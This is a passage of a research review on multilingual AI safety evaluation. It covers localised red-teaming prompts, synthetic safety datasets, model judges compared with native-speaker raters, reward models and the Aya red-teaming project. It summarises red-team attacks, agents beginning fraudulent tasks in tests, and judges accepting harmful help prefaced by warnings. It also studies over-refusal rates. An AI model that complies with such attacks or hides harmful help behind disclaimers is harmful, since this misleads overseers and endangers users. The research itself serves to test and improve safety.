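|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
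| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

English results poorly predict safety in the other languages. Olmo looks as safe as Qwen in English but gives harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts, while Llama is least safe in English.

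The localised column covers fewer templates than the translated one, so the averages aren't directly comparable. In a paired comparison, localisation lowered the rate of harmful answers for five of seven models. When only the fill changed, prompts with local and generic fills succeeded about equally often. The rewording that comes with localisation may therefore explain part of the difference.

Of the requests that broke a model with at least one of the two kinds of fill, only 40–45% did so with both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localised prompts expose failures that translation misses. That is plausible, but results would differ somewhat between any two sets of fills. In the WildGuard tests, 60–100% of unsafe answers came from templates that failed with some fills but not others.

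One of their examples starts from a request for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. Olmo-3-7B refused five German versions with generic fills, including one about football fans harassing a referee, but complied when the request named a far-right movement and targeted naturalised Germans. Translating the original request would not have produced that prompt. The new request is also much more serious than the original, but it keeps the original's label.

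### What the raters of MSafeTemp found

The raters had professional experience in safety or content moderation, and each judged 40 prompts. Their naturalness ratings averaged 4.43 out of 5 but varied widely by language. English and German scored almost 5, French 3.6 and Greek 3.4. Without English and German, the average is about 4.2. The audit covered only Chinese and ten European languages, so it provides no evidence about the quality of the Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic prompts.

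The raters endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called only 19% of the harmless labels wrong, and were unsure about or skipped the remaining 16%. The English and German raters endorsed 158 of the 160 labels they saw, so raters in the other nine languages endorsed only about 53% of the harmless labels. With one or two raters per language, this lower rate could reflect either worse data or stricter raters.

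The disputed labels affect training as well as measurements of over-refusal, because the training data pairs prompts labeled harmless with helpful answers. If the raters are right that some of these prompts are harmful, those examples teach a model to help with harmful requests.

### Training on MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several models on refusals and helpful answers from Gemma, mixed with general instruction data. They then applied DPO to pairs of answers sampled from the fine-tuned model itself. These are the percentages for four models that had already had some instruction training, measured on the HarmBench part:

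| | Attack success: before | After SFT | After DPO | Over-refusal: before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

SFT sharply reduced attack success in the three models that had much room to improve, but it also made them refuse harmless requests more often. DPO reversed most of that increase for Llama and all of it for Apertus-8B, but Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless prompts as before. All four models also lost 7 to 16 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data may be the cause.

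The training and test prompts come from different English sources but share a template method, so human-written prompts are a more demanding test. On the Aya red-teaming prompts, which native speakers wrote, the four models already had attack success rates of 2.1% or less. For a base version of Apertus-8B, without instruction training, the rate fell from 12.2% to 0.1% after training on the model-written data, so such data can teach a model to handle prompts that people wrote.

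Languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it. This is encouraging for languages with no safety data, but it also suggests that much of the benefit came from general practice at refusing rather than from local content.

### SEA-Guard: checking 3,200 samples

SEA-Guard begins with 53 categories of local culture, including food, festivals and politics, instead of English prompts. For each combination of topic, country and intended label, one model writes guidelines like those for human annotators. Another model then writes prompts in the voice of a local person of a given age and sex. The country matters because neighbouring countries can celebrate the same festival differently. At Songkran, the New Year festival, Buddhist bathing comes at the start in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand.

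A model labels each sample ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) through sensitive (0.5) to harmful (1). The harm score is the average

$$h = \sum_c s_c\, p_c$$

where $s_c$ is the value of step $c$ and $p_c$ the share of the ten runs that chose it. Scores below 0.33 count as safe and those above 0.66 as harmful. If two runs choose 0.5, five choose 0.75 and three choose 1, then $h = 0.775$ and the label is "harmful".

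Repeating the judgement helps when the model is uncertain, but it can't make up for missing knowledge. If the model doesn't recognize a word as a slur, all ten runs may label the sentence safe, giving a score of zero with no sign of uncertainty. The pipeline also discards samples whose label differs from the intended one, so it could remove a prompt that correctly uses a slur the model doesn't recognize.

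Thirty-two native speakers who had grown up in the region then checked 100 samples each. They rated 79.51% as high quality. Another 12.25% had awkward writing but correct safety labels, and 8.24% were poor in both writing and labels. Most of the poor samples were in Burmese, where the text sometimes mixed in Thai and English, so the regional average understates the problem for Burmese speakers. If the 8.24% rate holds for the whole dataset, there are roughly 70,000 poor samples per language.

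The data was still useful. On SEA-SafeguardBench, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 for classifying prompts and 75.2 for classifying answers, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for ShieldGemma, the strongest earlier guard model. Native speakers wrote or edited much of that benchmark, so the gain isn't only due to the test data sharing the style of the model-written training data. Some of the gain may come from the underlying models, which Tasawong and colleagues chose for their strength in the region's languages.

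### Comparing human and model authors

Neither audit had human-written items for comparison, so it is hard to know whether 8% is a bad error rate. The most direct comparisons come from outside safety.

In late 2023, Putri and colleagues gave 12 native speakers and GPT-4 Turbo the same 750 concepts and asked both to write quiz questions. 69% of the model's Indonesian questions and 51% of its Sundanese questions were free of errors. Of the Sundanese questions made by adapting and machine-translating English ones, only 15% were free of errors.

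People wrote more specific questions than the model did. Given the concept of crackers, people asked about *kerupuk rambak*, a particular kind, while the model generated a question about what crackers are usually made of. People also used terms that never appeared in the model's questions, such as *cimol*, a tapioca street snack. They used more distinct words overall (8,596 against 6,677), though they also wrote more questions.

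A year later, the gap had narrowed. Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, compared short stories in Sundanese and Javanese from six models and from native speakers. They also included machine translations of Indonesian stories that native speakers had corrected and localised. Two native speakers per language rated 50 samples of each. Fluency is out of 5, and the other columns show the percentage that both raters accepted:

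| | Sundanese: fluency | Correct | Culturally relevant | Javanese: fluency | Correct | Culturally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 5.0 | 100 | 96 | 5.0 | 100 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 80 | 96 | 4.5 | 96 | 68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.4 | 86 | 92 | 4.3 | 92 | 74 |
| Mixtral | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 2.1 | 0 | 6 |
| Corrected translations | 5.0 | 100 | 14 | 5.0 | 100 | 18 |

The two best models matched native speakers on cultural relevance but made more mistakes. The human stories had already passed a check that removed ambiguous ones, which helps explain their perfect score. In the corrected translations, editors made the language flawless and replaced names, buildings and food, but the stories were still rarely relevant to the culture.

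The choice of topics probably explains much of this. The native speakers and the models all worked from a list of cultural topics such as weddings and traditional games, while the translated stories kept the subjects of the originals. Putri and colleagues also supplied categories and concepts that people had drawn up. Both studies therefore show how well models write about local subjects that people have chosen for them, but not whether the models would have chosen the same subjects.

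Other evidence is mixed. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) summarises studies in which model text had a narrower vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer under-represented views than human text. A positive tone would be a particular problem when writing insults. But in Pranida and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's stories had about as varied a vocabulary as the human-written ones. Native speakers and a model judge checked the text in *UPDESH* (2025), a collection of harmless training data in 13 Indian languages. Only 27 of about 10,000 ratings were zero on a scale from 0 to 2.

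Human involvement doesn't guarantee quality. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir et al., 2026), three linguists checked samples from 12 Icelandic test sets. They found no valid items in one unverified machine translation, and no severely flawed items in a set that people had translated and localised. But a third set, supposedly translated by human experts, gave the country Turkey as *kalkúnn*, the bird. The linguists suspect that the translators used machine translation. Questions that GPT-4o wrote and people corrected were much better than unverified questions from another model.

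Models can thus write acceptable text in low-resource languages. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, now old models, wrote culturally relevant Sundanese. Results still depend on the generator and the language, as Mixtral's stories and SEA-Guard's Burmese samples show.

### What checking cannot recover

Supporters of native authorship can accept all this and still object to giving native speakers only the last step, as SEA-Guard does. CultureGuard, another pipeline, also has native speakers validate data that a model has generated and a classifier has filtered, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. The objection runs as follows:

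1. A harm can enter a dataset only if a person or a model proposes an item about it.
2. There are local harms that generators don't propose.
3. A checker can accept or reject items but can't add any.
4. Those harms therefore stay out of the dataset, however good the checkers are.
5. A model trained without examples of those harms will handle them worse.

SEA-Guard's 79.51% measures the quality of the items in the dataset. Nobody has measured how many local harms the dataset covers, because that would require a list of harms from outside the generator. Suppose a community has 100 distinct local harms, and a generator writes 80 items, of which 60 each describe a different real harm and 20 describe nothing real. Perfect checkers would remove those 20, leaving only valid items, but the dataset would still miss 40 of the 100 harms.

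The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third follows from the definition of a checker. In practice, a checker's comment may also lead the developer to add something, but then the checker is acting partly as an author.

The second premise is empirical, and its strength depends on how many harms it covers. Generators can produce some local slurs; MSafeTemp's Ukrainian prompts, for instance, include a derogatory wartime word for Russians. A generator with web search and thousands of attempts might find most harms that people have written about online. It would be more likely to miss those that circulate mainly in speech, which low-resource languages presumably have more of. Native authors miss harms too, so a fair comparison would identify which harms each group finds that the other doesn't.

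The fifth premise may fail for some harms. Training on MSafeTemp also protected languages that weren't in the data, and a model might likewise apply a general lesson about bullying to a local form it has never seen. This is less plausible for a coded slur, which the model has to recognise before it can apply any general lesson.

An experiment could test both doubtful premises. Native speakers from several regions would write red-team prompts in a language such as Hausa, without using a model. Several strong models would get the same instructions and web access, and would write prompts until no new harms appeared. A separate panel of native speakers, without knowing who or what wrote each prompt, would discard invalid ones and group the rest into distinct harms.

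If the authors found 80 harms, the generators 60, and 40 appeared on both lists, the authors would have contributed 40 that no checker could have recovered. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total, $80 \times 60 / 40 = 120$, which would mean that both groups had missed about 20. (The true number would probably be higher, because well-known harms are easy for both groups to find.)

Researchers would then train two copies of one model on equal amounts of data, one copy on each kind, and test both on harms collected by a third group. The same people would write the answers for both datasets. If the authors' list added almost no harms, checking would be enough. If it added many but both copies did equally well on the test, the missing examples would matter little for training, though a benchmark would still need them.

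A much cheaper first step would be to add a question to the checkers' form about which harms they expected to see but didn't. MSafeTemp's raters could comment on what had influenced their ratings of each prompt, but the form had no question about missing harms.

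## Rating studies: native speakers compared with model judges and with each other

Even if a dataset covers a local harm, training can still go wrong if a judge picks the worse of two answers about it. Language models now make most of these decisions. When native speakers rate the same answers, they usually agree with the models about blatant harm, but less often about subtle or local harm. Native speakers also disagree with each other, sometimes about whose norms should count.

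### One judge, two jobs

A model judge often picks the preferred answer in each training pair, and a model judge, sometimes the same one, then scores the trained model. Aakanksha and colleagues used GPT-4 for both tasks. Suppose such a judge fails to detect a certain Hausa slur and picks a fluent answer containing it over a clumsy answer without it. DPO then trains the model towards the answer with the slur. When the judge scores the finished model, it marks the slur as safe, so the developer sees an improvement.

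A judge's blind spot does more damage than random mistakes would, because it pushes the model in the same direction every time, while random mistakes would partly cancel out. Researchers can't detect a blind spot from the judge's own scores, so they need native speakers to rate at least a sample of the answers.

### How 95% agreement can hide missed harm

The simplest way to compare two raters is percent agreement, the share of answers to which both give the same label. This can look excellent when harm is rare. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, published the counts for 400 Japanese answers from one model, which both a model judge and human annotators had labelled:

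| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 370 | 19 | 389 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 370 | 30 | 400 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 381 of the 400 answers, or 95%, but accepting every answer would have produced 92.5% agreement because only 30 were unacceptable. The judge missed 19 of those 30.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

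$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. In the example, both would say "acceptable" by chance in $0.925 \times 0.9725$ of cases and "unacceptable" in $0.075 \times 0.0275$, so $p_e$ is about 0.9016. Kappa is then $(0.9525 - 0.9016)/(1 - 0.9016)$, or about 0.52. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0.

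For the other model in the test, agreement was lower (90%) but kappa was higher (0.62), because unacceptable answers were more common and the judge missed a smaller share of them (40 of 81). Kappa can also be misleading when almost all answers get the same rating. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual test of AI agents, reports a kappa of 0 on tasks that almost every attempt failed, even though the raters agreed more than 87% of the time. The full table of counts is more informative than either number and takes up little space.

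### The safety institutes' joint tests

The Japanese counts come from a test that government AI safety institutes ran together in early 2025. The institutes belong to a network founded in 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. A third model judged the answers, and annotators from the institutes then labelled them too.

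The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay, the rate was 5% or less. This order doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language, perhaps because the prompts differed. For instance, the Cantonese and Farsi sets had no prompts that tried to override a model's instructions, and those prompts caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. Some of the disagreement may have concerned refusals rather than safety. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases and differed more often over whether an answer was a refusal.

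The institutes wanted to measure how much safety in other languages differed from English, and the differences were at most about 10 to 15 percentage points. A judge whose error rate varies from 5% to 19% by language can't reliably measure gaps of that size on its own.

The most common mistake was accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, while the annotator thought the detail amounted to encouragement. A judge like this may well prefer a warning followed by help to a plain refusal when it labels preference pairs, and DPO will then train the model to write disclaimers.

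The judge also misidentified refusals. In Farsi it missed them unless they came at the start of the answer, and Farsi answers often explain first and decline later because a flat refusal can seem rude. In the Japanese test, annotators counted 376 refusals among 800 answers from the two models, and the judge missed 159 of them (42%). In Kiswahili, however, it found many more refusals than the annotators did. Over-refusal rates based only on a model judge may therefore be too high or too low.

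Among the 800 Japanese answers, the model judge rejected none that people accepted. Vij and colleagues consider this promising for a screening tool. However, the annotators could see the judge's verdicts, and some may have deferred to them.

The institutes reduced this risk in their next exercise, in July 2025, by keeping the verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet, although annotators could still look them up. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, in which two models acted as agents and used simulated tools to carry out 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were fraudulent and others risked leaking private information. Depending on the language, one model judge disagreed with the annotators on 15–36% of the tasks and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

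The judges were again mostly too lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, annotators counted it as a failure, but some judges let it pass because the agent hadn't finished. But in Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the annotators. The higher disagreement could come from the harder tasks, the different models or the annotators' greater independence, and we can't tell from the two exercises how much each contributed.

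### Toxic language in 28 languages

The broadest comparison, *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), covers the toxicity of text rather than the safety of answers. Professional translators localised 1,000 English prompts taken from Reddit. For most languages, native speakers also wrote 50 to 100 prompts, which had to contain no profanity, be hard to translate into English and touch on something that could offend people in the speakers' culture. Three annotators per language rated each text in eight categories, including insults, violence, bias and microaggressions (subtle slights such as "where are you really from?").

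The annotators had an average kappa of 0.62 with each other. Ten language models from 2023 and 2024 then rated the same prompts. GPT-4 Turbo agreed most closely with the annotators, with a kappa of about 0.40. Llama Guard had the highest percent agreement of the ten but the second-lowest kappa. Most of the prompts were harmful in some way, so a model could get high percent agreement by repeating the same few labels.

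Models rated insults, violence and sexual content well, but did much worse on microaggressions, bias and attacks on identity, which they tended to rate as either harmless or extremely harmful. Agreement also fell by up to about 10% from high-resource to low-resource languages. Culture-specific prompts make up less than a tenth of the corpus, so these averages mostly reflect localised American material. Local harms may be even harder for models to judge.

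The models in RTP-LX generally overestimated harm, while the judges in the institutes' tests underestimated it. Both errors may occur because models rely on obvious cues, such as an offensive word that makes a text look toxic or an opening disclaimer that makes an answer look safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) supports this explanation. It finds that model judges agree with each other especially poorly on cultural sensitivity, and concludes that they are better suited to judging clear surface signals than harm that depends on context.

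### Where judges do better

Several recent studies report better agreement. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the kappa between a model judge and native speakers on whether answers were safe was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. The annotators followed the same policy and scoring guide as the judge, so the agreement shows that a model can apply written rules much as a person does, but not that the rules cover everything a Marathi speaker would object to.

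*IndicSafe* (2026) reports lower values for the same three languages, but they too vary little by language (0.65 to 0.69). They vary more by subject, with 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for caste and gender discrimination, and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. For these languages, a prompt's subject seems to matter more than its language. A high average could therefore hide weak results on the local harms for which developers need native speakers.

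Studies of other kinds of rating found similar results. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares judgements of which answer is better and finds a kappa of 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese, though with one annotator and about 100 pairs per language. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, model judges matched human raters at least as well in low-resource languages as in others, with a correlation of about 0.8. The model judges also agreed with each other more than the human raters did. However, rating grammar is a different skill from recognising a slur, and judges that agree can all miss the same problems.

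Studies of the lowest-resource languages often have no native speakers to compare the model judge with. Nawal and colleagues tested models in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, but had native speakers check their judge, GPT-4o, only in English, Chinese and Hindi, with one student volunteer for each. In the lower-resource languages, they compared GPT-4o with a second judge from Google, and the two agreed on 73–86% of answers. GPT-4o also changed some verdicts when it read an English translation instead of the original. In one comparison, it kept 95% of its verdicts for Haitian Creole and 83% for Lao. Without a Lao speaker, nobody can tell which of the conflicting verdicts were right.

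### Reward models

Some developers train on a reward model's scores, so its errors carry directly into training. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on an English benchmark machine-translated into 23 languages. Each of its roughly 2,900 items has a prompt and two answers, and the reward model must pick the better one. On the 736 safety items, the ten best models scored an average of 6 points lower in translation than in English. One scored almost 12 points lower, while another scored 3 points higher.

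Newer reward models do better on M-RewardBench, according to *CroCo* (2026). But the test takes its correct answers from English, so a perfect score would mean only that a model gives the same verdict in every language. If Turkish readers would prefer the other answer, the test counts their preference as wrong. It also includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure cultural judgement directly in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers in each of ten languages. The best model was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All the models did well on safety and worst on values. Their choices also depended heavily on superficial features, such as whether the text named the culture.

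The good safety scores are less reassuring than they seem because models wrote both the good and the bad answers, and the safety prompts came from existing toxicity datasets, including RTP-LX. CARB is probably still a better guide to cultural behaviour than M-RewardBench. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with each of 17 reward models, CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in how well the trained models did on cultural tests, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench scores. However, GPT-4o graded part of those cultural tests, so this comparison also relies partly on a model judge.

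### Native speakers also disagree

The kappa of 0.62 between annotators in RTP-LX reflects considerable disagreement, but some studies find much less. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators rated answers from six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They agreed perfectly on which answers were refusals, and their kappa for harmfulness ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. Human ratings are therefore not unreliable simply because a language is low-resource.

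In the institutes' ten-language exercise, the four Korean reviewers often disagreed about answers that were safe but ignored the legal problem in the request. Some changed their minds when they rated the same answer again. Sometimes the model judge's explanation persuaded them. They recommended a scale with several levels instead of a yes or no. In another case, French and English annotators read answers with similar content about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator found them detailed enough to be harmful.

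A preference dataset can preserve such differences if enough people rate the same item. The 1,500 participants in PRISM (2024) came from 75 countries but talked with the models in English, so the dataset doesn't show how people judge answers in their own languages. The Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries but more languages. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, including Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the dataset, calls it the first preference dataset designed to have this kind of overlap between raters.

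When several people from each country rate the same prompt, researchers can separate disagreement within a country from differences between countries. If 60% of Italians and 40% of Indians prefer answer A, the countries have different majorities, but two Italians chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time. With only one rating per prompt, researchers can't distinguish this from a case in which all Italians agree.

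Ratings also depend on which answers people are shown. Answers from one model tend to resemble each other, and people can't express a preference that none of the answers represents. Community Alignment therefore generated sets of answers that deliberately differ. In safety data, a native speaker would have no good choice between two polite refusals that both treat a local custom as backward.

### Asking a model to stand in for a country

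Developers might hope to avoid recruiting raters by asking a model how people in a given country would answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this with 26 models and 864 survey questions about values, using 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They scored each answer by its distance from the country's average:

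$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\text{model's answer} - \text{survey average}|}{\text{length of the scale}}$$

On a question with answers from 1 to 4, the scale has length 3. If the survey average is 2.5 and the model answers 4, the difference is 1.5 and the score is $1 - 1.5/3 = 0.5$.

Prompting in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered the score by 0.050 on average, or 0.15 points on that four-point scale. The drop is small, but it affected nearly every model, including those built for Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues do not settle on a cause, since the models may simply be worse at these languages.

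Arabic prompts also reduced the differences between countries. The models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. A panel of simulated Iraqi, Moroccan and Sudanese judges would therefore often give the same answer. Asking about "an average" citizen brought answers closer to the survey average but narrowed their spread, which made views held by a minority even harder to see.

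Zahraei and colleagues' main finding, which they call the alignment veto, concerns refusals. They selected 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Models scored 0.690 when they answered these questions, but when they refused, the probabilities they had assigned to the possible answers would have scored 0.718. Some models therefore seem to hold information about local opinion that safety training stops them from expressing. However, the gap in average scores is small, and it disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions.

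### Whose norms should count

A high score in that study means only that a model matches public opinion. Whether local opinion or local law should decide what a model refuses is a separate question. Thailand's law against insulting the royal family is a good test case. De Wynter and colleagues point out that even a question about a monarch's role could produce an answer that some Thai readers find sensitive.

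One reason to follow local norms is that local users bear the consequences. A Thai user who posts a model's joke about the king may go to prison, while the developer in California will not. Native speakers also know which words hurt and why. A model that ignores local norms isn't neutral, because it follows its developer's norms by default. Zahraei and colleagues argue that this default is already in place without any input from the communities concerned, and that it harms some communities more than others. On the sensitive questions, models scored about 20 points lower for Algeria than for Palestine.

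The case for limiting how far a model defers to local norms is that a country's majority, its government and its minorities may want different things. A law against insulting a ruler protects the ruler, and a reformer may need help writing what it forbids. If most people in a country excused domestic violence, a model could truthfully report this, but it would be wrong to base its advice to a woman whose husband beats her on that opinion. Human-rights standards provide a limit that doesn't depend on one developer's taste. Critics may call these standards Western, although many governments outside the West have signed the treaties.

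Native speakers don't always prefer a gentler answer. When the institutes tested a prompt about denying girls an education, the English answer condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from schooling and only mildly disagreed with the user. The guidelines required the Farsi annotator to mark this answer as acceptable, but the annotator warned that such mild disagreement could reinforce sexism.

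Part of the dispute arises because "harmful" can mean that a text offends people, that it puts the user in legal danger, or that a model should refuse to write it. Native speakers are the best judges of offence, and local lawyers are the best judges of legal danger. Neither judgment settles whether the model should refuse, which is a policy decision that the developer should make openly and defend. With separate labels, a model could explain what the Thai monarch does and add that criticism is legally risky. This would resolve many cases, but not a request for satire about the king, where protecting the user's freedom conflicts with protecting the user from prosecution.

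Guidelines can also hide the annotators' own views. RTP-LX gave all its annotators the same statement of values, to use only when in doubt. In the institutes' test, the Cantonese annotator followed the rules and accepted an answer that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure, because it included a warning. The annotator found the rule questionable, but this appears only in the comment beside the label, which reflects the guidelines.

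### What a few annotators can represent

Most of these studies had between one and four annotators per language, usually professionals or researchers. So few people can reliably say whether a sentence is natural, what a slur means or whether nearly everyone would find a gesture rude, but they can't show how opinion is distributed. Suppose 20% of a language's speakers, perhaps members of one ethnic group, find a phrase deeply insulting. Three raters chosen at random would include none of these speakers 51% of the time and a majority of them only 10% of the time. Ten raters would include at least one 89% of the time, but the other raters would still nearly always outvote them, so datasets should keep every individual rating.

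Annotators aren't chosen at random. In the exit survey for RTP-LX, 34% of annotators said religion was not at all important to them, and 5% placed themselves on the political right. The results combine all the languages, so they don't show whether the three Arabic annotators resembled other Arabic speakers.

Where annotators live also matters. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and Farsi in the ten-language exercise. One person annotated the Farsi answers, and the Cantonese answers were judged against the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired under Canadian law, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations did not describe a violation there.

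Native speakers may also have little say in what they rate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines who did what in the joint exercises. In the ten-language exercise, Singapore led the design and ran the main tests. Kenya's institute annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but it has no recorded role in designing the exercise or running the tests, and it had access to the models only through Singapore. For the agent tests a few months later, Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks.

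## The Aya red-teaming project: native-written prompts and what training on them did

Native speakers wrote the prompts in the Aya red-teaming dataset, whereas in most rating studies they judge material that someone else chose. Aakanksha and colleagues collected the prompts at Cohere in 2024, labelled them as global or local harms, and tested whether training on one kind protects against the other. Training made their model much safer, but people wrote only a small part of the training data, and over two thirds of the improvement appeared even when that data contained no safety examples.

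### Writing and labelling the prompts

Paid native speakers wrote 7,419 prompts in eight languages. (The main Aya instruction dataset is separate and has 204,000 human-annotated prompts and answers, according to Cohere Labs' *Aya Datasets*.) The annotators worked from nine categories of harm: bullying, discrimination, graphic material, unequal treatment of groups, hate speech, non-consensual sexual content, profanity, self-harm and violence. For each prompt, they recorded the dialect and wrote two English translations, one conveying the message and one literal, without using Google Translate. They then marked whether the prompt was harmful everywhere or only in specific cultures or languages.

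The question about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated came from this procedure. Its English translation still needed a note to explain the harm.

About a third of the prompts are local, but the share varies a lot by language:

| | Prompts | Local (%) | Used in the training experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 49 | No |
| French | 813 | 45 | Yes |
| English | 987 | 42 | Yes |
| Spanish | 782 | 35 | Yes |
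| Hindi | 915 | 34 | Yes |
| Russian | 1,007 | 26 | Yes |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 24 | No |
| Arabic | 900 | 19 | Yes |
| Total | 7,419 | 34 | |

The Filipino and Arabic annotators may have understood the question differently, so their labels don't show that Filipino has more local harms than Arabic. According to the guidelines, many submissions answered the question incorrectly. The examples in the guidelines also mix several ideas of what counts as local. A question about consuming marijuana counts because many countries allow it. A mother's question about her "little monkey" also counts, because the phrase is affectionate in some languages and very offensive in Persian.

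Many of the local prompts are also easy for an outsider to recognise as harmful. One Hindi prompt asks how to threaten Dalits, a group at the bottom of the caste system, into leaving school. An Arabic one asks for words that would offend a Lebanese person. The Badjao question is harder to recognise because it contains no threat or insult. The local label covers both the easy and the hard prompts, which matters for the transfer results below.

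The nine categories also leave out fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, so an annotator who followed the list would have had no reason to write about a local scam like the Korean jeonse frauds.

### How much of the training data was human

The training experiments used only six of the eight languages because the model, Aya 23, didn't support Serbian or Filipino. This excluded the Badjao question. Most researchers wouldn't call any of the six languages low-resource, so the experiments provide little evidence about what the training would do in Hausa.

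The safety data for the six languages came from a three-step pipeline:

1. The researchers took 100 seed prompts per language, 50 global and 50 local.
2. Cohere's model Command R+ rephrased the seeds and wrote alternatives. Command R+ and a larger Aya 23 model then each answered the resulting prompts.
3. GPT-4 picked the better of the two answers.

This produced 5,457 preference pairs from 600 human-written seeds, or about nine pairs per seed. Native speakers wrote the seeds and later judged a sample of the trained models' answers, but they wrote none of the answers in the dataset, so it has no human safety demonstrations.

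The pipeline can produce many wordings of the same harm, but it is much less likely to add new harms, so the training data probably covers little more than the 50 local subjects per language in the seeds. The data also depends on at least one of the two models giving a good answer to each prompt, since GPT-4 could only choose between their answers.

Aakanksha and colleagues also needed ordinary data to preserve the model's general abilities. They machine-translated 10,000 English prompts and their preferred answers from an existing preference dataset, had Command R+ write a second answer in each language, and again used GPT-4 to choose between the two. GPT-4 chose Command R+'s answer over the translation in 64–80% of cases in Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish, but in only 43% of cases in Hindi, even though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers.

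### What training achieved

The researchers trained an early 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 on three mixtures: general data only, safety data only, and a realistic mixture with about 15% safety data. They used SFT on the answers GPT-4 preferred and then DPO.

Most of the main results come from the 15% mixture. On the dataset's English prompts, machine-translated into the other five languages, SFT reduced harmful answers by 56.6% relative to the base model, and SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. On 200 ordinary prompts per language, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the base model's 71% of the time. The study recommends DPO after SFT for its balance of safety and answer quality, although SFT alone was slightly safer.

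A follow-up by the same team shows how much of this the safety data contributed. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, give results for all three mixtures, as percentages:

| | Change in harmful answers: SFT | Change in harmful answers: SFT then DPO | Win rate: SFT | Win rate: SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | −41.4 | −39.2 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
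| 15% safety data | −56.6 | −54.7 | 67.4 | 71.0 |
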